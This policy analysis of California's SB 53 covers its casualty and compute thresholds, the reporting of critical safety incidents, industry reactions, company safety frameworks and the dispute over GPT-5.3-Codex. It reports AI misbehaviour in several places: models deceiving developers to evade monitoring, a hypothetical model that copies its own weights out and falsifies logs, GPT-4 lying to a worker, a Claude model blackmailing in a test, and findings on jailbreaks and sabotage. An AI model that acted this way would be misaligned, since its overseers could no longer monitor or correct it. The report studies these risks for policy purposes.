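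Neither the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nor the Senate's floor analysis gave a reason for halving the casualty figure. The committee listed the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but this change made it broader. Legislators may have traded it for narrower language elsewhere, though this is a guess. The same round of amendments removed "scheme, or course of conduct", stopped counting cyberattacks in which the model only assisted, and replaced "a serious or violent felony" with the short list of crimes, which leaves out arson and kidnapping.

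The lower figure probably matters less than those changes in wording. A pandemic would easily exceed either threshold, as would most of the disasters that worried SB 1047's supporters. The difference between 50 and 100 matters mainly for something like a chemical attack on a train station.

### Which developers the numbers cover

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later stages of training. A model that uses 7 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 4 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results) is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. SB 1047 had no explicit rule for adding the stages together. Counting the later stages matters because developers can put a large share of their computing into them.

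The revenue test, which separates large frontier developers from the rest, came from a proposal by Anthropic. The committee noted in July that the company had recently mentioned a $100 million threshold in its plan for a transparency law. Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't fall below the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

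In his veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for regulating by size. SB 53 dropped the $100 million training cost test but kept the compute threshold and added a test of company size. The legislature repeated Newsom's concern in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

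SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring less of a developer whose harmless model meets the size test. SB 1047 would have required that developer to arrange audits and be able to shut the model down, while SB 53 requires mainly documents. That is a reasonable answer to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 burdened basic uses of large systems. It doesn't address his complaint about a "false sense of security", because a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is still outside the law.

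The revenue test can make this problem worse. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a startup that had raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on computing to train a model, and had sales of $50 million. Under SB 53, the same startup would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, and would not have to write a framework or publish an assessment of catastrophic risk.

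The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a similar objection in a letter that the committee quoted in September. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the working group's warning that small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. DeepSeek is at least as strong a counterexample to the compute test, since it became famous for getting strong results from relatively little training compute. The best defense of the revenue test is that it identifies which companies can afford the paperwork, although revenue is very little help in judging whose model is dangerous.

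### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law lists four kinds of incident. Between July and September 2025, legislators narrowed three of them directly and narrowed the fourth, harm from a catastrophe, by narrowing the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights | Theft, escape or unauthorized access, if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | Always | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
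| A catastrophe happens | Unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable critical harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The same words |
| Humans lose control of a model | Behavior that no user requested, if it demonstrably increases the risk | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes "death or bodily injury" |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Critical failure of controls, if it demonstrably increases the risk | If it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

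For stolen weights and loss of control, a single injury is enough. A frontier model that escapes control and breaks one person's arm has caused a critical safety incident, although it's nowhere near a catastrophe. If it does $900 million of damage and hurts nobody, it has not. (The whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage.)

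The law's wording leaves unclear when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose someone with expert-level help from a model releases a nerve agent that could easily have killed hundreds of people, but the wind disperses it and three people die. The more natural reading is that no catastrophic risk has materialized, since the term refers to a risk of more than 50 casualties. But courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge could decide that the three deaths are harm from a catastrophic risk that partly materialized.

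Deception is the only item on the list that clearly requires no harm, so its conditions matter most for early warning. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", which excludes deceiving only a customer or a stranger. It must also do so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a company tests whether a model will lie about disabling its monitoring, and the model lies, the company has nothing to report. If the model does the same thing during an ordinary coding test, the exemption doesn't seem to apply, because that test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The company would then have to decide whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the law doesn't define.

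The exemption for tests is sensible because without it, a company that looked hard for deception would file more reports than one that didn't look. But most of the public evidence of deception comes from tests. The committee's examples of models evading oversight included GPT-4, which told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with impaired vision, and a Claude model that turned to blackmail in a fictional scenario. All of the examples came from research settings, and probably none would have been reportable. Large developers do have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, so some of this evidence should still reach the public.

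### Deadlines and confidentiality

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The trade associations complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more.

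If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer must still report it to OES within 15 days. The committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July after noting that New York's bill required reports within 72 hours. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped someone develop a biological weapon.

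That example may not trigger the final version of the rule, because the 24-hour deadline applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If nobody has released the weapon, there may be no harm yet, and the developer hasn't lost control of the model or its weights. A court might treat the weapon's existence as harm. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law does not clearly require it to.

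Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs them and developers to a secure portal for confidential submissions. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

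Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. Within OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use. OES and the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

Starting January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. With so few frontier developers, it may be hard to write a report that is both informative and anonymous. If a single company reports a single incident, almost any useful detail could identify the company.

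OES may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also violate California law.

### Four invented incidents

Suppose a criminal gang tells a frontier model to attack the computers that run a large California port, then leaves it to work alone for two days. The attack ruins $700 million of equipment and cargo but hurts nobody. This would have been a critical harm under SB 1047, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it. SB 53's threshold for damage is $1 billion, so the developer probably has nothing to report. The attorney general could argue that the attack might foreseeably have caused more than $1 billion in damage and that the $700 million is harm from that larger risk, but this argument depends on the broader reading of the law.

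If the attack had cost $1.2 billion, the developer would have to work out which losses count. Spoiled cargo is clearly property, but a shipping company's lost business may not be. If the gang had directed every step, the attack would not meet the definition even with $1.2 billion in ruined cargo, because the model would have had human supervision.

Suppose a model that a company uses to write software copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company and runs there for nine days before an engineer notices. The model is the company's newest, and no one is injured. SB 1047 listed the "escape of the model weights", so the developer would probably have had to report this as an event that increased the risk of critical harm. The July version of SB 53 would also have required a report, because the weights had left the company without authorization.

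Under the final law, whether a company must report a model's escape depends on how the model got out. If the model used a permission that somebody had carelessly left open, and hid nothing, the company has nothing to report. If it falsified its activity logs so that the company's monitoring would miss the transfer, it deceived its developer outside a test, and the company would have to report the escape if it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, as an escape of this kind very likely would.

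If foreign spies copied the weights of a frontier model that is good at designing pathogens, and the company discovered the theft the next morning, SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 would both have required it to tell the attorney general. SB 53 as signed would not, because nobody had been injured. If the thieves used the model a year later in an attack that injured someone, the company would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering the connection, but it might never discover it.

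Suppose a man with no training in chemistry follows a frontier model's detailed advice, makes a nerve agent and releases it in a train station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 45. Those 57 casualties exceed SB 53's threshold, so the developer must report the attack, and must do so within 24 hours if the man is still at large with more of the agent. SB 1047 would probably have led to the same result, although a court would have had to decide whether 57 people amounted to "mass casualties". Under either law, the developer could respond that the instructions were already public. That defense would be weak if the model had gathered scattered facts and corrected the man's mistakes, because no public source would have offered substantially similar help.

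If the attack had killed two people and seriously injured 28, it would be unclear whether it counted under SB 1047, and it would again count under SB 53 only on the broader reading. The attack would be on the news by the time a report was due, but the report would still be useful because the developer might be the only one who knew that its model had been involved.

### What the numbers settle

SB 53's figures make the law's subject clear. A company can no longer argue about what "mass casualties" means, and nobody can reasonably describe the law as a response to killer robots or offensive chatbots. But the figures only specify how bad an event must be. They give no reason to think one will happen, just as defining a major earthquake as one above magnitude 7 does not tell anyone whether to expect one. In December 2025, CalMatters still described the law's loss-of-control scenarios as "largely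 considered hypothetical".

Incident reports could help the state learn more about how likely catastrophic risks are. In a letter quoted in the Senate's analysis, the bill's sponsors wrote that SB 53 aims partly to "gather more evidence about" these risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argued that governments need to hear about incidents in time to stop them from escalating. The committee described the same purpose in September, but it also recorded that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

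Simple statistics show how much evidence the state could lose if it receives no reports of anything less serious than a catastrophe. Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in five years is e^(−5r), which falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.6. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above about three every five years, which is too high a limit to be reassuring. If developers also had to report near misses, and one near miss in 100 turned into a catastrophe, five years without a near miss would rule out any catastrophe rate above about 0.006 a year, a limit 100 times lower. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI, and the rate will change as models improve, but near-miss reports would provide much better evidence than waiting for catastrophes.

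A skeptic would also have a much stronger case that catastrophic risk is speculative if developers had been required to report near misses for several years and had none to report. Several years without reports under SB 53 would provide little evidence for that view.

The working group had good reason to advise starting with a short list, but the list doesn't have to consist mainly of injuries. The theft of a frontier model's weights is serious, and a company can recognize it without predicting what the thieves will do. Legislators had included it on the list in July.

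## Did the critics of SB 1047 accept SB 53?

Few of SB 1047's opponents endorsed SB 53, but most fought it less hard, and several praised parts of it after Newsom signed it. Among the larger opponents, only the trade group Chamber of Progress still argued mainly that the harms were hypothetical. The others mostly argued that the federal government should set the rules, or that California had chosen the wrong developers to regulate.

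### The votes

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the roll calls for SB 53, which can be set beside those for SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The unanimous Senate vote in May 2025 is weak evidence that critics accepted SB 53, because Wiener had not yet added the disclosure rules and a Senate committee analysis from that spring listed no opponents. The later votes are easier to compare with those on SB 1047. Among members who voted, support rose from 75 percent for SB 1047 to 89 percent for SB 53 in the Assembly, but only from 77 percent to 78 percent in the Senate, even though SB 53 demanded much less of developers. An election had also changed the membership of both houses, so the totals don't show how many legislators changed their minds.

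Newsom had previously vetoed a bill that passed with comfortable majorities, so his opinion mattered more. Johnson reported in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said Newsom's office had helped shape the final amendments.

### The AI companies

In 2024, OpenAI argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, but it did not call the danger unreal. It cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of the federal response. OpenAI kept arguing for federal responsibility even after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

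In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat some developers as automatically compliant with California's requirements. A developer would qualify by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or entering a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise.

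That is a fair point about testing, but the proposal went further. A developer would have qualified by signing, whether or not it kept its promises. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to federal evaluations, so it would probably have met California's requirements without doing anything more. The Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request "regulatory arbitrage".

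Legislators gave OpenAI only a small part of this by allowing OES to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said after the signing that it was pleased the state had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

News outlets disagree about how strongly OpenAI opposed the bill. Government Technology counted OpenAI and Meta among the most vocal opponents, while IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reported that neither had publicly opposed it. Lehane's letter may explain the disagreement, since he objected to the kind of duties SB 53 contained without naming the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that a year later OpenAI was asking California to add rules to the law.

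Meta complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would have made developers meet standards that did not exist. SB 53 answers this almost completely, because it lets a developer describe its own standards and then holds the developer to them. Meta's spokesperson called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. But in August the company had launched a California super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, according to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*.

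Google's position is harder to trace. Wiener told Tech Brew (2024) that Google opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their views on SB 53, and most industry executives then stayed neutral in public, according to the newsletter Project Liberty. But a company can stay neutral while its trade association opposes a bill, and Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that two groups that urged Newsom to veto SB 53 had some of these companies as members.

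Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53. In August 2024 it had told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse that bill. In its 2025 letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but concluded that AI would advance before Washington agreed on federal rules.

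Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and many competitors already did. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic and make it harder for a competitor to gain an advantage by cutting back on safety. This serves Anthropic's interest, but it is also a good reason to have the law.

### Investors and trade associations

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had invested in nearly 100 AI companies by 2024. In its letter to Wiener that August, a16z (2024) mainly warned that SB 1047 would burden startups, expose developers to new civil and criminal liability, and hurt California's economy. It argued more briefly that the state should penalize bad conduct instead of targeting the technology, since federal law already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It also called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil" and said auditors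 would have no standard measures of AI safety.

SB 53 addressed the complaint about startups with its revenue test. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, credited the law with "thoughtful provisions" for startups. But he still objected to regulating how developers build AI and wanted Congress to set a national standard.

The firm next made a constitutional argument. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argued that state laws would be less vulnerable to such a challenge if they regulated harmful uses of AI within the state's borders. In 2026, the firm's *The Evidence Gap* urged policymakers to build a better record of the costs and benefits of state AI laws, which judges could then use. This turns the earlier complaint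 about thin evidence into a legal argument. It also gives California a reason to collect information under SB 53, since the state might need it to defend the law.

In 2024, a16z also predicted that if officers had to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, as the version of SB 1047 then under debate required, their lawyers would list every conceivable danger and readers would learn very little from the document. This prediction matters more for SB 53 than for SB 1047. SB 53 has no perjury clause, but a company worried about the law's ban on misleading statements might also list every conceivable danger.

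The California Chamber of Commerce agreed in 2024 that regulation to promote AI safety was "critical". It objected to SB 1047's liability, shutdown duties and customer checks, none of which are in SB 53. By September 2025, the chamber and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), were arguing instead that company size was the wrong test. In a joint letter, they warned that by exempting smaller companies, the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

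Taken literally, this demand would have broadened a bill that the associations opposed. But they also wanted 60 days to correct any violation before a penalty, and no duties for a developer whose model someone else had substantially modified. The law they described would have covered more companies but required less of each. a16z and OpenAI wanted roughly the opposite, to protect small developers, so no version of the revenue test could have satisfied all of them.

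The associations repeated some of the old objection when they complained about the bill's whistleblower provisions. They argued that researchers working on new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk, so a "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a standard. After Newsom signed the bill, CCIA (2025) remained concerned about the combined effect of SB 53 and other new laws on innovation.

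The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked for a veto in August. It considered AI regulation of this breadth a federal matter and called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overly broad", but it objected mainly to the independent audits. Legislators removed the audits about three weeks later. The Assembly committee still listed the association as an opponent on September 11, but the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law*, from a startup lobby, the American Innovators Network (2025), supported the aim of transparency but also called for federal rules.

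Chamber of Progress changed its argument least. In 2024 it joined a coalition that asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) described the bill as "heavy-handed". In 2025 it objected that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", Gutierrez reported in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*.

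Before a catastrophe happens, no law could fully answer the objection that catastrophic AI risk is speculative. The claim that preparing isn't worth the cost is easier to dispute. Senator Scott Wiener's office noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols. These commitments suggest that some of the industry's most successful companies considered the risks worth spending money to prepare for.

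### Fei-Fei Li, Dean Ball and members of Congress

When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office published a joint statement by Li and the other two leaders of the working group in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). They wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, wording that is supportive but a little reserved.

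SB 53 addressed only some of Li's objections to SB 1047. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for misuse, but it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and does not cover bias or deepfakes. The working group had accepted compute as a first filter, and a crude filter does less harm when the companies it covers mostly have to publish documents. Wiener disagreed that one bill had to do everything. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, he said that other bills dealt with bias and deepfakes and that SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field".

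Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized SB 1047, also took a more favorable view of its successor.

In Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo had objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that the evidence was too weak for such a strict law, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had also opposed the bill. SB 53 consists largely of public reporting and whistleblower protection, which Lofgren and Eshoo had welcomed in the earlier bill. In June 2025, California House Democrats (2025) wrote to Senate leaders to oppose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and praised California's safeguards, "starting with transparency". They were defending the state's right to legislate, and can't have been endorsing SB 53's disclosure rules, because Wiener did not add those until July.

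### What Newsom said when he signed

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it was not based on "empirical evidence and science". The question in September 2025 was whether he thought SB 53 met that standard.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the working group's report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI "prudently and proactively" and wrote that SB 53 built on it. He didn't directly say that SB 53 had answered the objection that catastrophic risk is speculative, and he never used the words "evidence", "empirical" or "science". Much of the rest of the message is about federal regulation. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, further action would be needed to align the two sets of rules, and he encouraged the legislature to ensure that alignment.

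Newsom's office came closer in its press release that day, which described the report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" and SB 53 as "responsive to" its recommendations. A reader could infer that the report supplied the missing evidence and that SB 53 was based on it. But the working group had found the evidence of catastrophic risk to be growing and inconclusive, and had argued that this was enough to justify disclosure rules. If Newsom agreed, he accepted less proof for SB 53 because it required less than SB 1047. That position would be defensible, but he did not argue for it.

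### A met objection or a pretext?

The softer opposition could mean that SB 53 had answered its critics. Meta's and a16z's praise for the law matched the changes legislators had made, which would be odd if their original complaints had been insincere. Companies had also argued that regulation was a federal matter before they lost the argument about evidence. OpenAI did so in 2024, and a16z was already writing about interstate commerce that August. None of these opponents clearly went from denying the risk to calling it a federal matter. The closest was a16z, which had seen almost no benefit in SB 1047 and a year later was asking Congress for a national standard.

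There is also evidence that some of the arguments were pretexts for avoiding regulation. TechCrunch's *California’s new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don’t have to clash* (2025) reports that Meta, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those putting hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs for pro-AI candidates in state elections, and that the same forces had pushed for the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Someone who sincerely believes that Congress should regulate frontier AI can reasonably want federal law to replace state law. But that belief doesn't easily explain support for stopping states from regulating AI for a decade when Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws.

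The change in tone doesn't show whether the critics were sincerely skeptical of the risk or only concerned about costs. A sincere skeptic should object less to a cheaper rule, and a company that only cares about its costs would too. If the evidence of danger became much stronger, the skeptic would accept stricter rules, while the company would look for another objection.

### People who wanted a stronger law

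Some people who took the risk seriously thought the industry had accepted SB 53 because it required so little. The Center for AI Safety called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 and attributed the 2024 veto to pressure from industry lobbyists and national Democratic leaders. If so, the weaker law was more a result of politics than of a lack of evidence. The article *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* complained that the law specified no safety standards and required no independent verification. Both complaints are accurate, but the article went too far in calling the protections "largely voluntary" beyond basic reporting, because a large developer can be penalized for breaking its promises even though it chooses what to promise.

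Wiener described the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 as one from a liability law to a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The change went beyond method, because SB 1047 would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, which disclosure requirements don't do.

The bill's sponsors accepted the compromise. Encode's Sunny Gandhi called SB 53 a win for "the AI industry as a whole", and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) treated the signing as the end of a campaign of several years. They had reason to be pleased, since a year earlier they had ended up with no law. But Bengio and Hinton had considered even SB 1047 a bare minimum, and SB 53 falls well short of that standard.

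## What evidence has SB 53 produced since it took effect?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its sponsors wanted it to produce evidence about catastrophic risk, so a fair test is whether outsiders now know more because of it. After eleven months, they can read new safety documents from some of the largest developers and have seen one detailed argument over whether OpenAI kept a promise, but they can't see what companies have told the state in confidence.

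### The published frameworks

Most of the industry's safety frameworks are older than the law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that had published one before SB 53 took effect, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The law added a penalty for a large developer that does not follow its framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to SB 53 by publishing a new framework and keeping their older policies as separate documents. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it names as its framework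 under SB 53, on May 28, 2026, and kept its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI's two documents describe some of the same dangers, but the older one is much more specific about what the company will do.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
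| Model can automate cyberattacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | "High" level, with a list of required safeguards | Tier 2, with no safeguards listed for that tier |
| Model can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a goal | "Critical" level; OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3, with no safeguards listed for that tier |
| Loss of control | Mostly research categories, such as long-range autonomy | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls largely exploratory |

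In the newer document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures for every tier and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. A prosecutor could show much more easily that OpenAI had broken a promise to halt development than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

The newer document adds a description of how OpenAI detects, investigates and reports safety incidents. OpenAI also now has to consider much smaller disasters than before. Its threshold of 50 deaths is slightly narrower than the law's, which also counts serious injuries, though OpenAI uses the statute's definition elsewhere in the document.

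Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's two documents differ in the same way. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, which means California can't directly enforce Anthropic's most detailed commitments. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns on this subject, but the comparison with OpenAI supports the point.

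Companies can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. OpenAI explains that its voluntary policy uses different definitions and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. Still, companies have an incentive to put specific promises in the voluntary document, where breaking them is not a violation. The ban on misleading statements is the main remaining check on that document.

### The release reports

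SB 53's effect on the reports that companies publish with new models is harder to identify, because existing system cards can satisfy the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI had already been publishing these cards for years.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a model released five weeks after the law took effect, contains much more than the law requires. OpenAI reported that testers from the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It also reported that the model averaged 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo Research, another outside tester, measured its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people covertly.

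This is useful evidence about catastrophic risk, but OpenAI might well have published it without the law. The law's effect would be clearer if a company that used to release very little began to release more, or if a company that wanted to stop publishing had to continue.

### How companies revise their promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of the frameworks so far. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected every version still publicly available and compared successive versions from seven companies, tracing 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

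Companies failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the 392 material changes they made in the eight revisions for which they published an account of the changes. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed, and in the rest it mentioned nothing. Of the 306 changes that Zhu traced to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

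SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, but Zhu found no sign that companies had become more open since January. Companies failed to identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 percent to 72 percent, so the figures don't show that the law sped up the weakening.

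Zhu acknowledges that eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. They are also an imperfect measure of SB 53 because the largest of the five later revisions was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Excluding that revision still gives a figure of 67 percent.

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help classify the changes and check the classifications, and no other person classified them independently. The results of the checks often differed on whether a company had described a change clearly or only hinted at it, but they were much more consistent on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 64 percent.

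Some individual changes are more informative than the averages. In its 2026 framework, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so plainly in its change log. Microsoft moved from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and described this as aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice requires a review only once a year, so Microsoft may have treated a legal minimum as a reason to do less.

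xAI had one of the few numerical promises in the industry. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that in August 2025, a week after publishing this limit, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to it. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Zhu found, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it would decide whether risks were acceptable. This was one of 44 material changes in that revision, and Zhu could find no explanation from xAI for any of them. Whether xAI broke California law depends on whether it counted as a large developer and on what the law means by a "material" modification, which it doesn't define.

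Anthropic did publish a list of changes to its compliance framework. In June 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which doesn't show whether the threshold became stricter or looser. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers couldn't compare them there. Anthropic has been more open about its voluntary policy. It published copies with every edit marked for five of that policy's seven revisions, but not for the largest.

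Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since companies already know what they changed. It would also help SB 53 better serve its purpose, because evidence that a company is relaxing its rules is useful even to someone who thinks the rules were unnecessary.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

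OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The company had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but wrote in the system card that it could not rule this out.

The Preparedness Framework calls for security controls and protection against misuse when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and might deceive the people overseeing it or sabotage their research. A model that is good at hacking could do so more effectively, for example by breaking into the systems that monitor it.

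On February 10, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project had alleged OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

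OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

The disputed passage is a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the risk column that a model might get around its monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but it listed the misalignment safeguards in the other column without mentioning autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because people would look in the safeguard column to find out what OpenAI had promised to do. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since a company might reasonably skip a safeguard when the risk it addresses is absent.

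Another table in the framework leaves the matter unsettled. In a row about long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposed requiring a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any of its main risk categories. OpenAI could argue that the requirement applies only to autonomous models because the row is about autonomy, but its critics could answer that the condition, as written, depends only on the High rating.

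Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, is probably better evidence because it was written before anyone had a stake in the argument. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added the word "probably". This suggests that the Midas Project's reading was the obvious one, but that a careful reader could have some doubt.

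### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI told Fortune that its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks without help.

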